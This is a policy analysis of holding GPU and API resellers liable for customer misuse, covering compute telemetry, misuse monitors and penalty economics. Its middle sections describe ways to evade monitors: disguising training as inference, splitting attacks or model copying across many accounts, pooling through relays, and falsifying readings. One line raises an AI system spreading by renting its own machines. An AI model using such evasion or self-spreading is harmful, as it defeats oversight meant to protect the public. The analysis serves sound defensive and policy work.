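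The duty could move some customers to relays. Authorised aggregators and cloud companies would have to ask more questions, while relays would still ask few or none and charge a fraction of the price. The shift might be small, because most relay customers probably care more about the price than the questions, but the customers who moved would be those who most wanted to avoid a check.

Securities regulators have dealt with a similar problem by acting against the licensed firm that holds the unregistered broker's account. Gibraltar, the unregistered Bahamian broker, needed an account at Oppenheimer, and the SEC penalised Oppenheimer over it. A relay likewise needs accounts at a developer, a cloud company or an application builder. A law could require those firms to look for signs of resale and close the accounts that show them, whatever the customer declared at sign-up. Closing one account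 does little when a pool has hundreds, so the firms would also have to trace which accounts belong together.

Most of the relays in these studies serve customers in China, where American regulators have little power over the operators. Chinese law requires AI services to register, but Qian reports that most relays have not and that small ones usually escape punishment. Chinese authorities are not especially keen to stop the country's developers from using American models.

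Buyers can also refuse to use relays. Zhang and colleagues want researchers to publish the address and model version they used, and conferences to flag papers that rely on an undisclosed or unverified service. These rules could discourage relay use among researchers who need to publish, but would not affect someone who wanted a model's help with a cyberattack.

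## Tests of what a seller can learn about end use

A stockbroker sees the security, size, price and time of every order and can compare them with what the customer said on opening the account. A seller of compute or model access can check a customer's statements only against what passes through its own systems, which varies with the seller's place in the supply chain.

| Seller | Buyer's identity | Quantity | Type of workload | Content |
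|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU host (the data centre that runs the machines) | The direct customer, which may be a reseller | Chips, hours, electricity and network traffic | Can often infer it from measurements | No |
| GPU reseller | The firm that signs and pays | Chips and hours billed | Only what the customer declares, unless the reseller runs the machines or the host shares its measurements | No |
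| Model developer selling directly | The account holder, whom it verifies only in some cases | Every request | Yes | Yes |
| Model developer behind a reseller | The reseller | The reseller's total, and each customer's share only if the reseller labels its requests | Yes, request by request | Yes, but not whose it is |
| API reseller | The account holder, though many relay services ask for no name | Every request it bills | Yes | Yes |

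*Seeing is believing* (2025), a paper on finding wasted GPU time, describes cloud operators as having full access to the hardware but no view of the workload. Many tools that would give operators more information attach to the customer's own software, so each customer would have to install a version supplied by the operator.

### What a GPU host can measure

The simplest signals are the number of chips and the length of the rental, which every host records for billing. The 512 chips in the medical imaging example would provide about 1.1 million chip-hours in 90 days. That total limits how much training the customer can do, and measuring how busy the chips are would narrow the estimate.

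Other signals come from the way training works. In each training step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), calculate how to adjust the model's numbers (the backward pass), and apply the adjustments. If the job runs on many machines, they must also exchange their adjustments before the next step. Running a finished model, called inference, needs only the forward pass. Power draw and network traffic therefore tend to follow a steady cycle during training, while during inference they rise and fall with users' requests.

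Network traffic can show which chips are working together. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has run on a large commercial training platform since October 2024. The operator knew which machines each customer had rented, but not how many jobs ran on them. The system sorted 2,880 GPUs into 19 training jobs using one minute of records of which chips exchanged data, when and how much. The customers confirmed that the grouping was correct.

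The operator wanted to find slow machines, and none of its customers had a reason to hide anything. The platform was already devoted to training, so this is evidence that a host can group chips into jobs, not that it can tell training from other work. The grouping would still be useful. The medical company's 512 chips should appear as one job or a few, and if they appeared as 30 unrelated jobs, the reseller could ask whether the company was subletting them.

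The same method would group together chips rented under different names if they exchanged data within one data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises a verifier to assume that a cloud company's many customers may all be acting for one organisation.

*Mechanisms to Verify* also considers signals inside the chip. Training used to need more precise numbers than inference, but companies now train large models with low-precision numbers, so precision no longer reliably distinguishes the two. Monitoring whether a model's weights change in memory would give better evidence, since only training repeatedly updates them. The report estimates that this monitoring would take up to three years to develop.

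### Telling training from other work

Nvidia's GPUs have counters for power, temperature, memory use, clock speed and data transfer, which a host can read every second with almost no overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, that uses nine of these readings to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to recent data-centre models. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency. The classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate and mistook other work for training about 3 per cent of the time.

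The classifier worked well on unfamiliar hardware when it had learned from a variety of GPUs. The researchers left out one type of GPU at a time during training and then tested the classifier on it. When the work was not disguised, the classifier made no mistakes on eight of the nine types and was more than 99 per cent accurate on the other. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU did much worse, and was often less than 50 per cent accurate on data-centre chips. A host would therefore need training examples from varied hardware.

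Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both attacker and defender for five rounds, inventing 20 kinds of disguise and retraining the classifier against them. Some disguises mixed training with inference, and others made training resemble cryptocurrency mining. On disguises it had not been trained on, the retrained classifier was right about 95 per cent of the time on average. Against attackers who had studied how it worked, it detected between 43 and 87 per cent of attempts. A renter would not normally have that knowledge, but might get it if many hosts bought the same product from one vendor.

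Disguised jobs that used several GPUs were easier to catch, at rates of 99.6 per cent or more, because the chips had to communicate. This is encouraging, since any training run worth worrying about needs many chips. But the largest tests used eight GPUs, compared with 512 in the example.

The method also relies on readings that haven't been falsified. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a renter controls its own programs but not the machine's underlying system. A customer who rents whole machines and installs all the software on them might be able to send false readings.

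In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

They also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways, and tested a classifier on each disguise after training it only on the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises. For the fourth, which mixed long stretches of inference with brief updates to a small set of numbers added to the model, it detected 48 to 88 per cent. Adding a rule that looked for the short dip in power when a model updates raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises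 cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

A data centre could fit such probes, but a reseller that only rents capacity could not. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one chip.

These classifiers need examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that does not, and that is closer to a broker's comparison of trades with the customer's file. Kimpson recorded the current of one H200 while it did the work its operator had declared, inference and idle time, and built a model of the pattern. A monitor then raised an alarm whenever the current departed from that pattern. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

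The weak point is the reference recording. If the operator runs some training while the verifier is recording, the monitor will treat training as normal. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold cut detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The monitor still raised no false alarms and still caught undisguised training, so a simple check would not have revealed the problem. A reseller that let a new customer demonstrate its normal use would have the same problem.

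Metering a whole site's electricity would be cheaper than fitting a probe to each chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated a site meter and looked for the cycle of training, which repeats roughly once a second. The method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A day contains 288 recordings, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. Combining the evidence over a whole day reduced the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent per run.

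Only one of the eight disguises tested worked well: varying greatly how much work the chips did in each step. Even its strongest form escaped detection over a full day in only 13 per cent of runs. In a small experiment, training an equally good model this way also took 93 per cent more compute. At that rate, the medical company's $2.2 million contract would cost about $4.3 million.

Some legitimate work would set off the alarm, including large batches of inference and scientific programs that repeat a similar cycle. Batteries installed to smooth a site's power demand could hide real training. All these findings come from simulated data in which the main training run used nine-tenths of the computing load, so they are little evidence about one customer with 512 of a data centre's 4,000 chips.

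These tests would catch a customer who rented chips for video rendering and trained a model on them instead. A seller would learn little from them about the medical imaging company, which has already said that it is training a model. The tests have not shown that a host could distinguish a model that reads scans from one that designs proteins or writes malicious software.

### What encryption in use hides

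Cloud companies have long encrypted customers' data in storage and in transit. Confidential computing also protects data while the chip is working on it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the customer's part of the machine with keys that the host's software never holds. This protects the model, requests and answers in the processor's memory, in the GPU and on the links between them.

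The protection has grown stronger with each generation of chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 leaves its own memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected, but its successors encrypt both. In 2025, only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered this protection on the H100 for ordinary commercial use.

A customer with hospital scans has a good reason to want this, so a reseller could hardly treat the request as suspicious. The reseller would still have its billing records, and the host could still observe some physical signals. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, notes that data passing between the processor and the GPU still crosses a connection that the host can observe. Encryption should hide the data's content, but probably not when the data move or how much current the chip draws. Neither the reseller nor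 the host could see what the customer's programs do or run any check that depends on reading memory, such as watching a model's weights change.

Confidential computing could also give a seller more information. Before the customer's work begins, the hardware can sign a record of the loaded software that others can check remotely. Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that customers might eventually use it to prove facts about their work without revealing the rest. A customer might prove, for example, that it was running an approved medical imaging program. But the seller would need a list of approved programs, and a general training program would look the same whatever data the customer gave it.

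### Misuse in the text of requests

Model developers can read what customers ask, but the volume of exchanges makes them hard to monitor. Developers commonly have a second AI model read each exchange and score how suspicious it is, but this adds cost and delay.

Some developers instead monitor the main model's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it works, which contain traces of what it is doing. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector that reads them, trained on more than a million labelled pieces of AI agents' work. In tests it found 93.1 per cent of the harmful pieces, compared with 72.7 per cent for a second model that read the text, when both were set to flag no more than 5 per cent of harmless sessions. Running the detector on an extra GPU slowed the service by 0.6 per cent.

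Much of the harmful material came from automated attacks and outside suppliers, so real criminals may be harder to catch. Only the firm that runs the model can read its activations. An API reseller that forwards requests to a developer has only the text, so it would have to use the weaker method.

Developers also publish cases of misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators study the activity they detect, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and strengthen the safeguards. Like the totals of suspicious-activity reports in banking, these cases don't show how many others went undetected.

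### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom are malicious. A test that catches 99 per cent of the malicious customers finds 99. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 honest customers, it adds 9,999 false alarms. About 1 in 100 of the 10,098 flagged customers is then malicious.

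If *b* is the share of customers who are malicious, *d* the share of those the test catches and *f* the share of honest customers it flags, then the share of flags that are right is *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When few customers are malicious, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Alfano and colleagues' test had a detection rate of 93 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If those rates applied to whole customers and 1 customer in 10,000 were malicious, about 1 flag in 540 would be right. A provider could set the test to flag fewer customers, but it would then miss more misuse.

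The provider has to investigate the flagged accounts, because closing them all would cut off about a hundred honest customers for every malicious one. At half an hour per customer, 10,098 reviews would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly a year's work for three people, and new flags would keep coming in.

A second test could shorten the list of flagged customers. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 98 malicious customers and 100 honest ones would remain, so about half the remaining flags would be correct. But two programs that read the same text will probably make many of the same mistakes. Information about the customer is a more independent check. A series of questions about breaking into servers is less worrying from a verified security company than from an account opened yesterday with a prepaid card.

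In model sales, a customer file is most useful for checking whether requests fit the customer's declared business. When they don't, a reviewer could ask the customer for an explanation and restrict the more dangerous functions while waiting for the answer. If the customer gave no reasonable explanation, the provider would close the account and report it. Brokers already look for such explanations when a customer's trades are out of character.

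The provider can also apply the test to a group in which malicious customers are more common. Suppose only 10,000 customers apply for a version of the model with fewer restrictions on security research, and 1 in 100 of them is malicious. The same test would flag 99 malicious customers and 99 honest ones, so half the flags would be right, and one person could review all 198 in a few weeks. Requiring written approval for sensitive functions, as brokers do for options, would therefore make monitoring more accurate as well as keep some people out.

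### One customer in many accounts, many customers in one

Most detectors judge one conversation or one account at a time. A customer can evade them by dividing a harmful project among accounts so that each part looks innocent. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that a monitor reading one conversation at a time caught these divided attacks about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

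The researchers then built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a second model. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one, it caught 81 to 87 per cent of attacks and wrongly refused about 2 to 3 per cent of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75 per cent with a similar rate of false alarms. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66 per cent and the ordinary one 55 per cent. The ratio in real traffic is probably far higher, and the researchers found that the new monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large.

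Mass copying of a model is a similar problem. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, planted groups of 50 copying accounts among real users' chat records and tried to find them from their questions alone. Testing each account separately found almost none. A monitor designed to detect groups of accounts asking related questions caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. When the copiers mixed ordinary questions into every account, the best version caught them in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks.

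The planted accounts made up at least 14 per cent of the accounts in each test, far more than they would at a large developer. When the share was 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that both worked and kept false alarms low. The monitor also flagged honest testing as copying. A customer that used ten accounts to measure a model's mathematical ability triggered it in most weeks.

Detection also has a mathematical limit. If a group of honest users who behave exactly like the copiers appears in a share π of weeks, a test with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the copiers at most α ÷ π of the time. For example, if such a group appears in one week in ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, it can catch at most a tenth of the campaigns. A relay service that forwards real people's requests presents this problem because its traffic may be no different from theirs.

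Khilar cites two cases from Anthropic's September report. In one, a campaign sent more than 151 million exchanges in three months through about 3,500 accounts, or several hundred a day from each. Anthropic connected the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. In the other, a relay forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six a day from each, which is an ordinary amount for one person.

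Knowing who owns the accounts would help a great deal. In one of Khilar's tests, the provider already knew 30 per cent of the copying accounts, as it might from payment or network records. It then found 96 to 100 per cent of the whole group by looking for accounts with similar questions, although the test assumed it knew the group's size. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reaches a similar view of monitoring in general. A provider can build up evidence about a customer only if the customer keeps the same account, so stronger identity or payment checks would make throwaway accounts harder to get and monitoring more useful.

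Pooling causes the opposite problem. Suppose a reseller sends the requests of 5,000 people through one account, and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest users. The account will have about 50 flagged users in an ordinary month, and chance alone will often move that number up or down by seven, so one malicious user who raised it to 51 wouldn't stand out. The developer can still judge each request by its content, but it can't see that six slightly odd requests came from the same person, and closing the account would cut off 4,999 others. TechInformed reported that one proxy network mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests to hide it from Anthropic's detectors.

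Labelling each customer's requests with a fixed code, modelled on the European market-access rules, would remove much of the problem, but a relay that hides its existence won't label them.

### Which harms a seller could notice

A seller can detect the largest training runs from the quantity of compute alone. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips working at the same rate as the medical company's, and no host could overlook a customer of that size. A seller that knows who owns the customer can also tell from the chip count whether a Chinese-owned company has breached the export threshold. Both are hard to detect when the customer divides the work among unconnected hosts. A seller can detect the copying of a model from the quantity of use when the copying goes through a few busy accounts.

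A model's help with a cyberattack, a fraud or a weapon is visible only in the content of the requests, so only the model developer and the API reseller can detect it.

Some harms are invisible to every seller. Many capable models are free to download, and a customer can run one on eight rented chips. The host would see a small inference job but not the requests, and no developer would receive them. Sellers also can't detect a false purpose for a 512-chip training run, because the host can see the training but not its subject, and no developer is involved. A telephone call to the hospital that is supposed to supply the scans would give better evidence of what the medical company is doing than any of these measurements.

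## When it makes sense to hold an intermediary responsible

Calling the hospital takes staff time and could cost the reseller a contract worth more than $2 million, while the people the call might protect are strangers. The reseller has little reason to call unless the law gives it one. Legal scholars have worked out when the law should do this and when it would only add cost.

### Kraakman's conditions

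In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who neither committed a wrong nor were its main beneficiaries, but might have prevented it. He called such people gatekeepers if they could disrupt the wrong by refusing to cooperate. An accountant, for example, can stop a fraudulent share sale by refusing to approve the accounts. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board.

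Kraakman saw this liability as a supplement to punishing wrongdoers directly, with the same problems of practicality and cost as any other kind of enforcement. It makes sense when four conditions hold:

- Penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter enough of the harm.
- The intermediary has too little incentive of its own to prevent the harm.
- The intermediary can detect and stop the harm at a reasonable cost.
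- A wrongdoer refused by one intermediary cannot easily find another.

### GPU resellers

Direct penalties should work fairly well on the medical imaging company if it is what it appears to be, because its founders have assets and reputations in the United States. They work badly on a shell company, which its owners can abandon, or on a parent company in China that has no assets an American court can seize. Peters (2026), the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that violators use increasingly complex international networks to disguise what they do.

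A GPU reseller has an incentive to check that a customer can pay, but it earns the same profit whether the chips train a medical model or a weapons model. Spier and Van Loo (2025) discuss a similar problem with online platforms in *Foundations for Platform Liability*. American courts and legislatures largely exempted platforms from liability, partly because they believed market pressure would make platforms police bad actors. Spier and Van Loo argue that this economic reasoning needs updating, in part because many of the harms fall on people who don't use the platform. Compute rental is an extreme case because hardly any of the people a dangerous model might harm are the reseller's customers.

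A GPU reseller can stop a customer at once by switching off the machines. It can also count chips and hours and ask who owns the customer's company, at little cost compared with the profit on a large contract. But it can't reliably tell what a customer's model is for, so holding it liable for the customer's purpose would punish it for something it had no good way to detect.

A refused customer can more easily go elsewhere if its order is small. Many firms can supply eight chips, fewer can supply 512, and very few can supply 32,000. Suppose each reseller's check independently stops a bad customer 90 per cent of the time. A bad customer that tried ten resellers would still have a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Gatekeeping is therefore much more promising for large clusters than for small ones.

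### API resellers

Direct penalties are weaker against misuse of a finished model. The customer may be one person on another continent with a throwaway account, and even if that person were caught, a fine would do little to remedy the harm from a biological attack.

Incentives differ sharply among API resellers. An authorised aggregator needs the developer's goodwill, so it already has some reason to remove customers who break the developer's terms. A relay service attracts customers partly by asking no questions, so checks would drive some of them away. The developer loses money when a competitor copies its model, but bears much less of the cost when a customer uses the model to defraud strangers.

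An API reseller is better placed than a GPU reseller to detect misuse because it handles the text of the requests. It can also block a single customer in seconds. But most customers spend little and most warnings are false, so investigating a warning can easily cost more than the customer is worth.

API resellers fail the last condition most clearly, because a refused customer can quickly find another seller. The model developer comes closer to meeting it, because a closed model runs only on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The developer is therefore the better gatekeeper for most misuse, though it still relies on resellers to identify customers.

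### Three standards of liability

Under strict liability, a reseller pays whenever a customer causes the harm, however careful the reseller was. This gives the reseller a reason to use everything it knows, including hunches that no rule could list, and regulators don't have to define a proper check. But risky customers become expensive to take on, even if they turn out to be honest, and a small reseller that could not pay the fine would lose little more from a terrible customer than from a bad one.

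Under a reasonable-diligence standard, a reseller is liable only if it failed to take the care a sensible firm would have taken. Most broker rules work this way. A firm that has done the required checks can accept an unusual customer without fear of liability, but it gains little from doing more. If the standard is a list of documents, for example, the firm has little reason to do anything beyond collecting them.

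A bare duty to keep records penalises the reseller for an incomplete file, whatever the customer does. It is easy to enforce, because an inspector can see whether the file exists, but it gives the reseller almost no reason to refuse anyone and no reason to read the file. The records mainly help investigators after misconduct, which makes the customer more likely to face a penalty.

Gadinis and Mangels's *Collaborative Gatekeepers* proposed a duty between diligence and record-keeping. Gatekeepers would report any client conduct they suspected was wrong, but would not have to do anything more to stop it, according to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017). The duty would add to existing liability instead of replacing it.

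A reseller that reports a customer can keep the customer's business, so a modest penalty for staying silent might be enough to make it report. But the customer's work continues until the agency that receives the report acts. With a 90-day rental, the agency would have to act within weeks.

### When refusing a customer pays

A fine deters a reseller only if its expected cost exceeds the profit on the sale. If the 512 chips each rent for $2.50 an hour for 90 days (2,160 hours), the contract is worth about $2.8 million. At a 15 per cent margin, the reseller earns about $415,000.

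Now suppose the reseller knows the customer is a front for a prohibited company, and the fine is twice the value of the transaction, or about $5.5 million. If *p* is the chance of being caught, the expected fine is *p* × $5.5 million, which exceeds the profit once *p* is above 7.5 per cent. This threshold is the margin divided by the ratio of the fine to the transaction value (0.15 ÷ 2), so it doesn't depend on the price per hour.

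The maximum civil penalty for a violation of the main export-control statute is currently twice the transaction value or a fixed amount, whichever is higher. *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) gives the fixed amount as $374,474. That amount did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented publication of the price data needed for the yearly adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026).

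Because of the fixed amount, the law deters small violations more strongly than large ones, relative to the profit. A rental of eight chips for 90 days is worth $43,200 and earns the reseller about $6,500. With a fine of $374,474, the expected fine would match that profit at about a 1.7 per cent chance of being caught.

The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. Each row keeps the same contract and margin.

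| What the reseller would lose if caught | Chance of being caught above which refusal pays |
|---|---|
| Half the contract's value | 30% |
| The contract's value | 15% |
| Twice the contract's value, the current maximum | 7.5% |
| Four times the contract's value | 3.75% |
| Twice the contract's value, plus $10 million in future profits | 2.7% |
| Twice the value of the chips, at $25,000 each | 1.6% |

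The first two rows are realistic because the government seldom imposes the maximum. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, about $252.5 million, exactly twice the value of its illegal shipments. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* calls this uncommon, since most settlements are for less. A firm that expects to negotiate a smaller penalty will turn business away only if the chance of being caught is higher.

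A bill before Congress would allow penalties of four times the value of the transaction. It would also raise the statute's basic fixed amount from $300,000, before inflation adjustments, to $1.2 million, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). Senators John Kennedy and Andy Kim introduced a Senate version. Peters supported higher penalties, telling Congress that the present ones do not deter enough or create a culture of compliance.

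The row with lost future profits represents the other sanctions. Besides the fine, a federal notice reposted by Public Now lists revoking a firm's licence and banning it from exporting controlled goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it will consider putting foreign persons involved in evading the November 2026 rule on the Entity List, whose members generally can't be sent controlled goods without a licence. For a reseller that depends on a steady supply of new chips, these sanctions could easily matter more than the fine.

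The last row accounts for the possibility that the relevant transaction is the sale of the chips, not the rental, because the November rule mainly regulates shipments and transfers of chips to data centres. The fine could then be far larger, but it might fall on the exporter or the data centre's operator instead of the reseller. The 512 chips are also below the rule's threshold, so the calculation shows how a penalty of this size works and doesn't predict what this reseller would pay.

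Nobody knows the actual chance of being caught. Peters said the volume and complexity of violations outpaced his staff's resources. His office had $87 million in fiscal year 2025 to police all American exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, of which AI chips are only one kind.

### When the reseller only suspects

Resellers seldom know that a customer is a front. Suppose 1 in 100 customers placing orders like this one is a front, a proper check costs $5,000 and exposes half of the fronts, and a reseller serving a front has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. The expected fine for serving a front is then about $1.1 million, compared with a profit of $415,000.

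Under strict liability, the reseller saves about $691,000 for each front the check exposes. The check exposes one customer in every 200 as a front, so it saves an average of about $3,500 per check, which is less than it costs. A reseller that cared only about profit would skip the check unless the chance of being caught were at least about 26 per cent.

Under a reasonable-diligence standard, the same check also protects the reseller from fines for the fronts it misses. This raises the average saving from checking to about $9,000, which gives the reseller a reason to check. This is a strong argument for a diligence standard where enforcement is weak and checks are imperfect, as they are for compute. The argument depends on the regulator being able to tell a real check from paperwork filled in for show.

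Strict liability has the opposite effect on model access. A customer who spends $20 a month brings in $36 a year at the same margin. If the reseller faced a $10,000 fine for each malicious customer it was caught serving, it would do better to close an account once the chance of a fine exceeded 0.36 per cent. If 1 in 100 flagged customers is malicious and the authorities discover half of these, the chance of a fine is 0.5 per cent per flagged account, so the reseller would close them all, although 99 in 100 belong to honest people.

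### Four designs compared

The conditions and the sums can be used to compare four ways of dividing the work between a reseller and its upstream provider.

| Design | Who knows the customer's name | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check only | The reseller | Prohibited owners, and banned customers who return under the same name | False purposes, and orders split among resellers |
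| Declared use, with a duty to notice contradictions | The reseller | Growth, subletting or requests that don't fit the declaration | A false purpose that fits everything the reseller can see |
| Name kept by the reseller, with a code passed upstream above a size threshold | The reseller, and the authorities on request | One customer spread among several resellers | Orders below the threshold, and dishonest resellers |
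| Controls held by the upstream provider | Nobody, unless the provider also requires a check | Oversized orders and dangerous requests, even if the reseller is careless | The purpose of a training run, and banned customers with new names |

An identity check is the least expensive check, and export law already gives resellers a reason to ask about ownership. It mainly affects Kraakman's first condition, because a customer whose name is on file is easier to punish. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* adds that a provider that accepted only genuine legal entities might stop an AI system that tried to spread like a computer worm by renting its own machines.

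A declared use gives the reseller something to check the customer's activity against. If a customer declares that it will use 512 chips for 90 days for medical imaging, and the statement is false, the reseller has grounds to end the contract and a prosecutor has some evidence of intent. The duty needs a written list of the contradictions a reseller must look for, or resellers will be judged with hindsight. For compute, the list might include payment from an undisclosed company, connections from an undeclared country, and a single cluster that turns into dozens of unrelated jobs. For model access, it would cover the subject of the requests. A diligence standard suits this design, but somebody has to inspect the reseller's files, because a reseller that earns $415,000 from a customer has a reason to overlook contradictions.

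The code would work like the number that identifies a large trader to each of its brokers. A neutral registry would issue one to each ultimate parent company. A data centre could then limit the total compute one customer had across the centre's resellers, and the registry could do the same across data centres.

A lower threshold makes splitting an order among resellers slower and more conspicuous, but it also covers more honest customers. A customer that wanted 5,120 chips would need 21 resellers to stay below a threshold of 256 chips with each, and 82 to stay below a threshold of 64. A size threshold would not suit model access, because a few requests can be enough to do harm, so API resellers would have to attach a code to every customer.

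Upstream caps and misuse filters, modelled on the Market Access Rule for brokers, do not depend on the reseller's honesty. Upstream firms are also fewer and usually richer than resellers, so fines deter them more and a refused customer has fewer other suppliers. This design does best on Kraakman's last condition, but it gives the upstream firm no information about the person behind the account.

When a reseller and its upstream provider, such as a data centre, both have to check customers, each may relax because the other is checking. If their checks are independent and each catches 80 per cent of bad customers, together they catch 96 per cent. If both relax and each catches only 60 per cent, together they catch 84 per cent. The law can reduce this risk by giving the two firms different jobs, with the reseller responsible for verifying the customer's identity and the upstream provider for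 limits on use.

For GPU rental, the code adds the most to an identity check, because sellers can measure quantity and the easiest way to evade controls is to split the order. For model access, the developer's own controls matter more, and asking customers to declare their intended use is most useful when they want the sensitive functions.

### Objections and replies

Customers object that checks would expose private information and trade secrets. A company's use of compute can reveal that it is preparing a new model, and the cloud companies upstream often develop AI themselves. But resellers and hosts already hold the billing data, and Heim and colleagues argue that most of the useful facts can be gathered without access to a customer's code or data. More detailed checks, such as finding out what data a model was trained on, would need that access today, which is a good reason not to require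 them.

Codes only partly address the objection, because if a reseller has just three customers with more than 5,000 chips each, the data centre can probably guess who they are. The registry could reduce this risk by reporting to the data centre only when a customer passes a limit.

Small resellers object to the cost of checking customers. Full checks on 200 customers at $5,000 each would cost $1 million, but if only six customers were above the threshold, the cost would fall to $30,000. Fixed costs are harder to reduce. A compliance officer on $150,000 a year would take a fifth of the margin of a reseller with $5 million in sales, but only 1 per cent of the margin of one with $100 million. Small firms could share an officer or buy the checks from a specialist. Exempting small resellers would be a mistake, because customers who wanted to avoid checks would choose them. The threshold should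 therefore depend on the customer's size, not the reseller's.

Government help would also reduce the cost, but it has declined recently. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that export-control penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) likewise finds the Commerce Department emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. A large cloud company can hire lawyers to interpret a new rule, while a reseller with three employees is more likely to guess or to turn the customer away.

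Resellers may start to refuse whole countries or sectors, as banks have closed accounts for whole groups of clients because examining each one cost more than the business was worth. With the margin above and a 20 per cent chance of being caught, a reseller under strict liability that could not check individual customers would refuse any group in which more than 37.5 per cent were fronts. If being caught also cost it $10 million in future profits, that threshold would fall to about 13 per cent. Harsher sanctions therefore lead resellers to exclude more honest customers. A diligence standard reduces the problem by protecting a reseller that checks a customer from Kuala Lumpur and accepts it. A rule could also require written reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal.

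These replies don't help customers whom the law itself excludes. In 2023 Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on Chinese access to cloud computing because American firms could lose market share while China built its own capacity. The November rule is narrower, with a threshold and provision for licences, but its early effect seems large. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure doesn't show how much of that business was harmless, or how much will resume once customers obtain licences.

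A related objection is that the customers most worth stopping will use something else. Someone refused access to a closed model can download and run an open-weight one, whose developer has published its weights. For model access this objection is often right, so checks are worth having only where the closed model can do something dangerous that open models can't. That is a reason to focus checks on the strongest models and their most sensitive functions, and to relax them as open models catch up.

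For compute, the substitutes are smuggled chips and chips made in China. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has data showing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, and it expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China while still running finished models overseas. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about a million of them, so refusing one customer 512 chips makes little difference.

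Customer checks can make a large cluster slower and more expensive to assemble, even though they were never meant to stop smuggling. The November rule still covers American chips in a foreign-made server, as Morrison Foerster explains. Whether the delay is worth the burden on honest customers depends on how quickly Chinese chips improve, which no rule for resellers can control.

The most serious objection is that AI resellers have no equivalent of FINRA to license and inspect them. Without one, nobody would define what diligence requires, data centres would have no good reason to trust a reseller's checks, and customers' declarations of intended use would go unread.

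Upstream providers could fill some of the gap by supervising resellers under contract, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. But they profit from resellers' sales and compete with some resellers. An industry association would have a similar conflict of interest, and members that exchanged customers' details might break antitrust law. Egan and Heim recommended that the government publish guidance on how far antitrust law allows compute providers to share information.

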